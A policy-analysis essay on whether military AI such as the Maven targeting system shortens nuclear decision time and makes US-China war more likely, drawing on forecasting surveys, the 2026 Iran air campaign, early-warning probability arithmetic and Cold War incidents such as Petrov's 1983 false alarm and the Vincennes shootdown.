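Hu and colleagues say that their 1.3 per cent closely matches a 1 per cent baseline from this earlier survey. But that baseline is the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe anywhere in the world by 2045, which is a different event over a much longer period. The survey's questions about nuclear use by any country before 2030 are a better comparison. Superforecasters gave a 0.5 per cent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack and a 0.1 per cent chance of a launch caused by a false alarm. Experts gave 1 and 1.3 per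 cent respectively. Hu and colleagues' estimate for the United States and China alone is therefore about twice the superforecasters' total for the whole world, and more than half of the experts' total.

The two studies also give different estimates for Taiwan. The median expert in the survey thought a Chinese invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Experts typically attributed only 10 to 15 per cent of that risk to the United States and China, so if other risks stayed the same, the US-China part would have to grow about tenfold or more. The growth could be smaller, because an invasion might also suggest that the world was more dangerous in general. In Hu and colleagues' network, however, even a successful Chinese takeover raises the risk only from 1.2 to 2 per cent.

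### Where AI and decision time would fit

None of these studies includes AI or decision time as a variable in its estimate of escalation. In Kwong and colleagues' China crises, the only use of AI is a faked photograph of a general's arrest. All participants had to assume that China could launch on warning, meaning it could fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads landed. The results therefore can't show how the risk would change if Chinese leaders had longer to decide. Hu and colleagues mention that simultaneous crises could leave less time for decisions, but their network has no event for this.

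Williams and colleagues came closest. They asked how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk AI there. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster said 7 per cent. This suggests many experts already see AI in nuclear command as a substantial part of the risk. But they did not ask how likely countries were to use such AI, whether it would shorten decision time, or what AI might do in a conventional crisis.

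The survey also covered false alarms, which matter here because less decision time leaves less opportunity to check a warning. Experts thought a launch on a false alarm was slightly more likely than a deliberate attack, while superforecasters thought it was only a fifth as likely. If AI doubled the chance of a false-alarm launch and changed nothing else, the combined risk of both kinds of attack would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent on the experts' figures, an increase of more than half. On the superforecasters' figures, it would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 per cent, an increase of a sixth. AI's effect on the total risk therefore depends heavily on how much of the existing risk comes from false alarms.

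A model that included decision time would need to define it, for example by counting it as short when leaders have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning. It would also need the chance of nuclear use in each case. Suppose that chance in a severe crisis is 2 per cent when decision time is short and 1 per cent when it is long, and that AI increases the share of severe crises with a short decision time from 20 to 60 per cent. The risk per crisis would then rise by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. If AI gave leaders more time, the calculated risk would fall.

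AI could also affect several links. If it made a first clash, its escalation into war and nuclear use each 10 per cent more likely, the total risk would rise by 33 per cent. A separate link would be needed to cover SIPRI's concern about AI that helps to find a rival's nuclear forces. However, the median respondent to Williams and colleagues' survey thought that easier detection of missile submarines would not change the risk of catastrophe.

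Among the experts, 64 per cent thought that ending the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack would reduce the risk, but 8 per cent thought it would increase the risk. Some of the 8 per cent argued that the United States would be unable to act quickly enough in a crisis. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a later article from the same project, in which respondents rated a shared crisis communication system as more promising than changing the president's authority. Such a system could help leaders check a warning without slowing their response.

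To estimate the effect of decision time, researchers could give each participant the same crisis twice, once with ten minutes to respond and once with an hour. Comparing each person's two answers would remove much of the variation between individuals, which is so large that it would hide the effect if researchers compared separate groups. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in a million could still agree that the shorter deadline doubles it.

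## How military AI shortens the time between warning and action

The first premise of the argument about AI is that it shortens decision time, which is how long leaders and commanders have to act on a warning. People who say that AI speeds up war often mean something else, such as that commanders use less of the time they have or that a force carries out more strikes in a day. AI can change any one of these without changing the others.

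Decision time depends on both sides. Suppose an attack takes T minutes from its first detectable sign to impact, the defender needs s minutes to notice the sign and tell someone with authority, and a response takes e minutes to carry out. Then:

decision time = T − s − e

If T is 30 minutes, s is 10 and e is 5, the defender has 15 minutes to decide. If the defender uses AI to cut s to 2 minutes, it has 23. The attacker's AI can't make a missile fly faster, but it can reduce T by shortening the preparations that would have given the defender an early sign.

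Commanders may not use all the time they have. Someone with 23 minutes to decide might approve a strike in one minute because a recommendation is already on the screen. A faster pace of operations can also reduce the time for each decision without bringing the deadline closer. If 23 decisions arrive together and all are due in 23 minutes, the commander has an average of one minute for each.

### From sensing to strike

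Most published numbers on AI in targeting concern the Maven Smart System, software that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the Joint Staff, the US combatant commands and NATO allies use it, and that it may now have about 80,000 users.

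The sequence begins with sensing. US drones and satellites collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images it collects in a day. Maven's image-recognition models search the footage and draw a yellow box around possible targets. The time saved is hard to estimate because, without the software, nobody would have looked at many of the images. For a defender, this is mostly a benefit, because a missile launcher that leaves its shelter at dawn is more likely to be noticed the same morning.

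Analysts then have to combine reports from different sources. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Maven to bring 179 data sources together. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, a commander could have an analyst finish a 100-minute task in three minutes, or spend the full 100 minutes on analysis.

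Faster reporting can also directly increase decision time. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew flying towards an air-defence battery half an hour away would once have learned of it with almost no time to turn, but would now have nearly the whole half hour.

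The largest claimed time savings are in identifying targets. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the US agency for satellite intelligence told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, an hour's work takes 72 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) repeats a similar estimate from a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who said that a decade ago about 20 intelligence officers needed some 250 days to find 200 to 250 targets, and that AI now does the same work in a week.

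But a fast identification can be wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The data are old, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. Still, if people have to correct many of the labels, they lose some of the time saved by faster identification.

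Maven also proposes ways to strike a target, ranking the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work once required moving information by hand between eight or nine systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by strategic importance. After a strike, the combined system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude because Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

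The one figure Ford cites on human approval is that an operator can reportedly sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That would cut the time used per target from two minutes to 45 seconds, but the figure doesn't suggest that the operator had a 45-second deadline.

Software saves much less time at the last step, execution. A user can order a strike from the same screen, but Ford points out that weapon range, flight time and munitions stocks still limit the pace. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs an hour to reach a target 800 kilometres away. Suppose finding the target and planning the strike used to take three hours. If AI makes those steps fifty times faster, the whole sequence shrinks from four hours to about 64 minutes, a speedup of less than four times.

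The best evidence on Maven is about how many people targeting requires. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the help of more than 2,000. A commander could use the freed staff to check each target more carefully or to strike many more targets.

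### "Intelligentized" warfare in China

Chinese military writers use the word "intelligentized" for warfare that uses AI in sensing, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. In a 2017 study for CNAS, the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese officers' discussions of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. Some of those officers expected people would then have to leave many decisions to machines.

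These writings describe what Chinese officers expected or wanted, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese systems can do today. SIPRI says that all nine nuclear-armed states, including China, are investing in military AI partly to make faster decisions. Maven's speed mainly affects how long Beijing would have to respond to an American attack. Washington's decision time depends more on how fast China's forces can prepare and strike, and Chinese figures comparable to Maven's are lacking.

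### The air campaign against Iran

These tools were used on a large scale in the US-Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500. He said AI tools could turn processes that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

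Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These figures imply that the pace fell from 1,000 strikes on the first day to about 450 a day until 11 March, and then to about 280 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign settled after three weeks, which is slightly higher but still far below the first day's total.

The pace of strikes fell a long way while the software was available, which suggests that target selection was not the main limit. The opening day probably drew on a target list prepared long before. The War Department reported that Cooper later told senators the results came from "months of careful planning". After that day, the pace would have depended more on the number of aircraft and munitions and on how many worthwhile targets were left. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026)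 cites Axios's sources as saying that by July Cooper was warning Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted the list.

It is also unclear how much faster AI made the opening attack. CSIS says that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If so, US forces managed more than half as much in 2003, without Maven. The two figures may not be comparable, since "scale" could refer to bombs or flights rather than targets. Or the tenfold gain may be in output per analyst, which would fit the evidence from the 18th Airborne Corps.

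Officials have confirmed that AI helped choose targets and plan strikes, but they have not disclosed how many of the 13,000 targets it found first, or how long people spent on each. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

### The school in Minab

The campaign's worst known targeting error came on its first day, when a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence records still listed it as a military site.

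Accounts differ on AI's role in the error. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. US officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Both accounts could be true if an outdated record created the mistake, software copied it into a list, and reviewers missed it.

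Later reporting supports the officials' emphasis on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again.

The planners had little need to hurry, because the United States chose when to start the war and the target was a building that could not move. They had months to check a recent photograph, so a shortage of decision time does not explain the error. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November, so this account could change.

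### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can affect even people who understand the machine well. SIPRI notes that a user may have too little time, or too much data, to assess a recommendation, and that machine-learning systems make this harder because their reasoning is difficult to follow.

Ford cites claims that this happened in Gaza, where the Israeli military used a program called Lavender to list 37,000 people as targets. Under pressure to approve more strikes, some operators reportedly treated its output "as if it were a human decision". An account of Maven also described operators rapidly clicking "Accept" again and again. Ford says he cannot judge these claims from outside. Fast approval does not prove carelessness, because an operator may need only seconds to confirm an obvious missile launcher.

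More accurate software does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong targets that get approved, because reviewers may check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch four-fifths of the errors let ten wrong targets through. If a better system gets only 1 per cent wrong, but reviewers trust it so much that they stop checking, ten wrong targets still get through. Reviewers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so some loss of attention is likely as systems improve.

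The time available for each target also depends on the number of reviewers. At 80 approvals an hour, one operator could review 1,000 targets in 12.5 hours. Ten operators working eight hours each could spend almost five minutes on each target. Maven saves so much staff time elsewhere that an army could assign the extra reviewers. However, Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

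Software could also help reviewers. The Decoder describes a proposal to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check might well have caught the error at Minab. But it would help only if someone acted on the alert, and according to CNN, officials had already ignored similar alerts. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

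### How conventional AI could affect nuclear decisions

SIPRI warned in 2025 about AI outside nuclear forces, partly because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. US early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear attacks. If an AI-assisted cyberattack disabled such a system during a conventional war, the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

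Ford has the same worry about target lists. The most efficient way to win a conventional battle may be to destroy the enemy's command posts, some of which may also control nuclear missiles. More than 2,000 of the 13,000 US targets in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, were command-and-control sites. Suppose software put 300 Chinese command posts on a list and officers approved each in 45 seconds. An officer could easily miss that one of them served a nuclear missile brigade. If a strike destroyed that post, Chinese leaders would lose contact with some of their nuclear forces and have to decide quickly what the loss meant. The loss could also give them a reason to fire nuclear missiles first.

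AI may also change the advice that leaders receive. SIPRI divides decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend a response. Even a map can push a leader towards action if it shows ambiguous movements as a threat. Predictions are more dangerous when they concern intentions, because false beliefs about intentions lead to miscalculation and intentions are hard to predict. Software can use the laws of physics to calculate where a missile will land, but whether the other side is bluffing depends on fear, pride and politics, about which there is much less useful data.

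Leaders might not know that AI had shaped the advice they receive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns of false confidence and thinks errors could spread through connected systems. For example, an image model might mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers. A language model could then include "launchers leaving base" in a summary, and a second system could count that summary as a separate report. The president would hear of two sources that seem to agree, although both depend on the same mistaken label. In a crisis, Shanahan writes, there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

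The risk that a mistaken warning leads to a nuclear launch depends heavily on how a country controls its weapons. The United States and Russia can each launch within minutes on one leader's order. China may require a collective decision, and SIPRI says it typically stores warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime. Both practices would slow a Chinese response to a mistaken warning, but they would offer much less protection if China adopted launch on warning, as the Carnegie workshops assumed it could by 2029.

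SIPRI describes the subject as underexplored and offers no case in which conventional AI has shortened a nuclear decision. It explains how this could plausibly happen, but how often it would happen in a crisis is unknown.

### Objections to the premise

The formula for decision time supports the serious objection that AI can give leaders longer to decide by warning them earlier. Conley's cockpit example is good evidence that this happens in combat. Shanahan also accepts that better early warning could be stabilising, although he expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits. The gain depends on reliable warnings. If a system warns leaders ten minutes earlier but they need fifteen minutes to work out whether it has made a mistake, they have less time to decide than before.

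Ford argues that AI could help even when it adds no time for a decision. After a warning of nuclear attack, a US president might have only a few minutes and a short list of prepared options. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, staff would struggle to work out a new plan before the deadline. A decision-support tool could produce one and estimate how many civilians the plan would kill. Ford grants that the president might decide better with hours or days and many human advisers, but neither would be available then.

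This is a strong argument about the quality of a decision, and it rightly compares AI with what a president has now rather than with an ideal. But Ford's comparison leaves out that a president who spends two of six minutes reading new options has two fewer minutes to ask whether the attack is real. A tool that helped check the warning would be more valuable than one that improved the retaliation.

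Another objection is that leaders, not software, set the pace of war. The Iran campaign mostly supports this objection. Trump chose the date, planners prepared for months, and strikes slowed while the software kept working. Leaders can also refuse to be rushed in a long crisis. Shanahan notes that a decision on nuclear use could take days or weeks in some scenarios, but only minutes in others.

But leaders set the pace under pressure from a rival. Cooper praised AI for helping US commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Military planners call the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting the OODA loop, and many believe that the side with the shorter loop usually wins. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both believe this, they may fear that pausing would give the other side an advantage, and could feel unable to use time they actually have. A delay would be much more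 dangerous for the United States in a war with China than against Iran, where it was strong enough to wait with little risk.

The US military has not made AI in nuclear command a priority. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that such AI brings both opportunities and risks. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) returns to the subject and finds that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on protecting command systems from cyberattack. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping humans in authority.

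This reassessment makes a machine-ordered nuclear launch look unlikely in the near future. It does much less to address SIPRI's concern about conventional AI, which could affect a nuclear decision through its use in planning and intelligence analysis.

### The pledge to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote this wording from a White House statement. Two months before the Lima meeting, at a summit in Seoul, China did not sign a declaration on military AI that called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Scharre and Depp, who had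 argued for a commitment like the one made in Lima, consider it a valuable first step.

*Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the US position at the time as requiring a human "in the loop" both for informing and for executing nuclear decisions. The Lima pledge is narrower because it covers only the decision itself. If software reported a 95 per cent chance that missiles were on their way, a president could order a launch on that basis without breaking the pledge. The pledge also sets no minimum time for the human to decide.

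Ford calls the subject "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to hand such a decision to a computer. He mentions one partial exception, a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was apparently designed to launch the country's remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear strikes and contact with the general staff was lost. Ford believes Russia still has it in service. Russia was not part of the Lima pledge, though by SIPRI's count just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised some form of human control by mid-2025.

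The pledge is not legally binding, and a new US administration has since taken office. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the principle from nuclear weapons to every airstrike that uses AI. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because it covers an operator who clicks "Accept" every 45 seconds.

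An earlier agreement could do more to give leaders time to decide. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an American system reported that Chinese missile units were preparing to fire, a working line to Beijing would let US officials ask about it before the president had to decide. Someone in Beijing would have to answer the call, and US officials would still have to judge whether what they were told was true.

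## Why less time to decide can make war more likely

Even if AI leaves leaders less time in a crisis, the argument still depends on lost time leading to miscalculation and miscalculation leading to war. But an extra ten minutes helps only if people can learn something in that time that would change their decision, and most mistakes in a crisis don't start a war.

Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines a crisis in 2030 in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel. AI systems on both sides classify each move as a threat and recommend a stronger response, and the crisis ends in a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The story clearly illustrates how the premises could fit together, but it is fiction, not evidence that they do. Governments could also make many phone calls in 48 hours, and the outcome depends on their failing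 to do so, which Johnson attributes to systems that favour a fast response.

### Acting before the second report

Haste can cause mistakes by leaving no time for a second check. Suppose a country has two independent early-warning sensors, such as a satellite and a radar. Each detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000.

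Over 10 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the first sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that a single alarm signals an attack is about 1 per cent.

The second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms, but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. If both sensors give an alarm, the chance of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Leaders who have to act before the second report arrives are acting on a 1 per cent chance of an attack, when a short wait would usually have shown that there was none.

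A general formula gives the same results:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. The odds before the alarm matter just as much. If leaders in a severe crisis think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that day, a single alarm raises it to about 50 per cent, although the sensor is no more accurate. Leaders are therefore most tempted to skip the second check when relations are already very bad.

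The second report is much weaker evidence if the sensors share a flaw. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that set off both sensors, the second would seem to confirm about 1,000 of the first sensor's 10,000 false alarms, and two alarms would mean only a 9 per cent chance of an attack. Even if just one false alarm in a hundred had a shared cause, the chance would be 47 per cent.

Early-warning programs that use AI could share flaws. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. Two programs trained on the same simulations might well make the same mistake. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also warns that an enemy could hack or deceive the software.

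More time also doesn't guarantee that people will check. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. These participants did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its bad advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

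AI could also allow time for another check. If it analysed the radar data in one minute instead of five, the second report might arrive before the deadline. AI's effect on the risk of miscalculation therefore depends partly on whether militaries use it to speed up the checks or the response.

### When striking first looks safer

Even leaders who doubt a warning may be afraid to wait. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He described a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

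The same reasoning can lead a state to strike pre-emptively, which means attacking a rival that it believes is about to attack. Suppose a state loses 100 units if its rival strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if there is peace. If it waits and the chance of an attack is p, its expected loss is 100p. If it strikes first, it loses 60 for certain, because it starts a war even if the rival had no plans to attack. Striking first therefore leads to a smaller expected loss only when p is above 60 per cent.

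If AI helped the country find and destroy more of its rival's missiles before launch, the harm from striking first might fall to 30, which would lower the threshold to 30 per cent. In the early-warning example, a single alarm in a severe crisis meant a 50 per cent chance that an attack was under way. A leader with a 60 per cent threshold would wait for the second sensor, but one with a 30 per cent threshold would strike.

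The fear is reciprocal because each side must also consider the other's threshold for attacking. Suppose each government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other wants war, and a false alarm would raise that estimate to 35 per cent. A government with a threshold of 60 per cent would still wait after a false alarm, but one with a threshold of 30 per cent would attack.

Its rival can work this out. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-five chance of such a false alarm, the danger it faces rises from 20 per cent to 36 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). This is above its own threshold, so the rival strikes first, even though it has had no alarm and neither government wanted war.

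Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears an attack. Nuclear weapons provide a lot of crisis stability if enough of them would survive a first strike. If an attacker would still lose its largest cities, striking first is almost as bad for it as being struck, so it would gain from striking first only if the chance of being attacked were close to 100 per cent. AI would have to make a first strike on China's or Russia's nuclear forces vastly more effective to lower that threshold to 30 per cent.

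Conventional forces are easier to destroy by surprise than nuclear forces. Chinese missiles could destroy dozens of aircraft parked at a US base in Japan, and American aircraft could find and destroy the missile launchers, so each side risks losing weapons if it waits. This incentive to strike first is likely to be stronger at the start of a conventional war over Taiwan than in a nuclear crisis. A minority of the experts in Kavanagh's survey expected an invasion to begin with such a strike.

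### Overrated weapons and vulnerable missiles

Leaders can also misjudge their own strength, even when they have plenty of time. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won. If both put their own chance of winning at 50 per cent, each expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30 from a war. Any settlement that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than war. But if each thinks its AI gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 75 − 20 = 55, and no settlement can give both sides 55 out of 100.

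Untested AI could easily cause this kind of mistake. A government can count a rival's ships, but it can't observe how well the rival's software works or know how its own software will perform against an enemy trying to fool it. Horowitz argues that people often overrate a new technology at first, and cites research showing that overconfidence makes war and miscalculation more likely. A short demonstration or an easy victory over a weaker state could make a government overconfident in its AI. The Iran campaign, for example, did not test Maven against an enemy as strong as China.

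Mixing conventional and nuclear forces can also create false beliefs. SIPRI's concern about shared satellites and command posts applies to missiles too. China's DF-26, which can reach the US territory of Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war, US commanders would want to destroy the launchers threatening Guam, and might not know which ones had nuclear warheads. If one launcher in five did, ten successful strikes on launchers chosen at random would have an 89 per cent chance of destroying at least one nuclear launcher. Beijing might see the start of an attack on its nuclear forces in strikes that Washington considered part of a conventional battle. Software that found launchers faster would bring on this inadvertent escalation sooner.

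Horowitz replies that nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. He accepts that shared command systems weaken this argument. It is much harder for a state to plan for losing contact with half its nuclear forces, without knowing why, than for losing a battle.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, gives leaders more time to decide. A president whose missile submarines are safe can wait to see whether a reported attack is real, because the submarines can still retaliate after it lands. A leader who expects to lose the whole arsenal has only the minutes before impact to decide whether to launch. AI that made submarines or mobile missiles easy to track could therefore shorten decision time much more than faster targeting software does.

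AI could plausibly make mobile launchers and submarines easier to track. Horowitz describes drones that could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and sensors in narrow stretches of sea that could detect submarines passing through. AI could combine the data almost immediately. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, has tried to train AI to outperform people at tracking at sea.

But a launcher's location is useful only if a weapon can get there before the launcher moves away. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If AI and nearby strike drones cut the delay before a strike from half an hour to ten minutes, the area would shrink to a ninth of that.

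An attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of the launchers. With 50 launchers and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, two or three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 8 per cent. Horowitz considers submarines hard to track because underwater drones are small and short of power, and because communication under water is difficult. Even watching the narrow passages that Chinese submarines use would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries.

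These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will soon make a successful first strike possible, but a government may still act on the fear of one. Horowitz says that fear of faster conventional war could lead states to adopt launch on warning, or to give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Either policy would leave less time for checks in every later crisis, even if the fear behind it was mistaken.

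### Three incidents

Three Cold War incidents show how people have used the time they had. In the clearest case of a false alarm, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a malfunction, because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. The cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds.

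The five reports came from one satellite system with one flaw, so they were little more evidence of an attack than a single alarm. Petrov could ask the radar operators, who had seen nothing, but at first any missiles would have been too far away for radar to detect. More time would have helped. Petrov told the BBC that 23 minutes later he realised that nothing had happened. A faster system that sent the alarm directly to the country's leaders would have bypassed his judgement.

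Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the alarm. That may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have wondered why an attack would involve only five missiles. But Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, so relations with Washington were very bad and Soviet leaders might have found the alarm easier to believe.

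The American U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Union on 27 October 1962 was a much slower incident. The pilot was in Soviet airspace for more than an hour and found his way out using the stars and help from a navigator on the radio. If fighter pilots from the two sides had met, they might have had only moments to decide whether to fire, but Khrushchev had until the next day to decide how to respond. By then it was clear that the plane had not been a nuclear bomber. He wrote to Kennedy, complaining that his side could easily have mistaken it for one, and agreed in the same letter to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

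The danger in 1962 would have been much greater if Soviet leaders had had to respond while the plane was still over their territory. Extra time helped because the plane's behaviour gradually showed what it was. More time would have helped the fighter pilots less, because they could not ask the other side what it was doing.

In the third incident, on 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from the Iranian city of Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for a fighter about to attack and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

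The crew used those minutes to radio warnings, which got no answer, and to look for the flight in a timetable, where they missed it. Some of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's combat system correctly recorded it climbing. Investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

A few more minutes might have prevented the shooting, because the aircraft would have kept climbing and someone might have noticed. But the captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had judged the aircraft harmless with no more time. The *Vincennes* crew also had good reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, another American ship, the *Stark*, had not fired in time, and an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

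The *Vincennes* is the strongest of the three cases for the claim that less time causes miscalculation, but the crew also ignored correct data from the ship's computers. Software that alerted the captain that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the airliner. Greater speed alone would not have saved it, because the ship already had the data.

### From a mistake to a war

None of these incidents started a war between great powers, but they slightly support the third premise because they show how close a mistake can bring armed forces to fighting. Three incidents are too few to estimate the size of the risk with much confidence. Even if each had carried a 50 per cent chance of war, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all three ended peacefully.

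CNAS's point that truly accidental wars are rare is therefore a serious objection. Their rarity suggests that political leaders usually stop a mistake from becoming a war. After the *Vincennes* incident, Iran believed the attack was deliberate, but it had weeks to choose a response. It took its case to the United Nations and did not declare war on a much stronger country. In 1962 Khrushchev also had time to see what had happened. In both cases, people at sea or in the air had to decide very quickly, but leaders in the capital then had much longer to decide how to respond.

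AI could affect the two kinds of decision differently. If it shortens only the time for the first, there may be more incidents like the *Vincennes*, but leaders will still have time to contain them. The risk of a great-power war would rise much more if leaders also felt they had to retaliate within the hour.

Leaders can create this kind of pressure themselves, as they did before the First World War. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, European governments had more than a month to prevent a war. But Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, and Germany later gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so its generals feared delay, and their fear made a settlement much harder. However, historians still argue about how far German leaders wanted a war anyway, so haste may have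 been only part of the cause.

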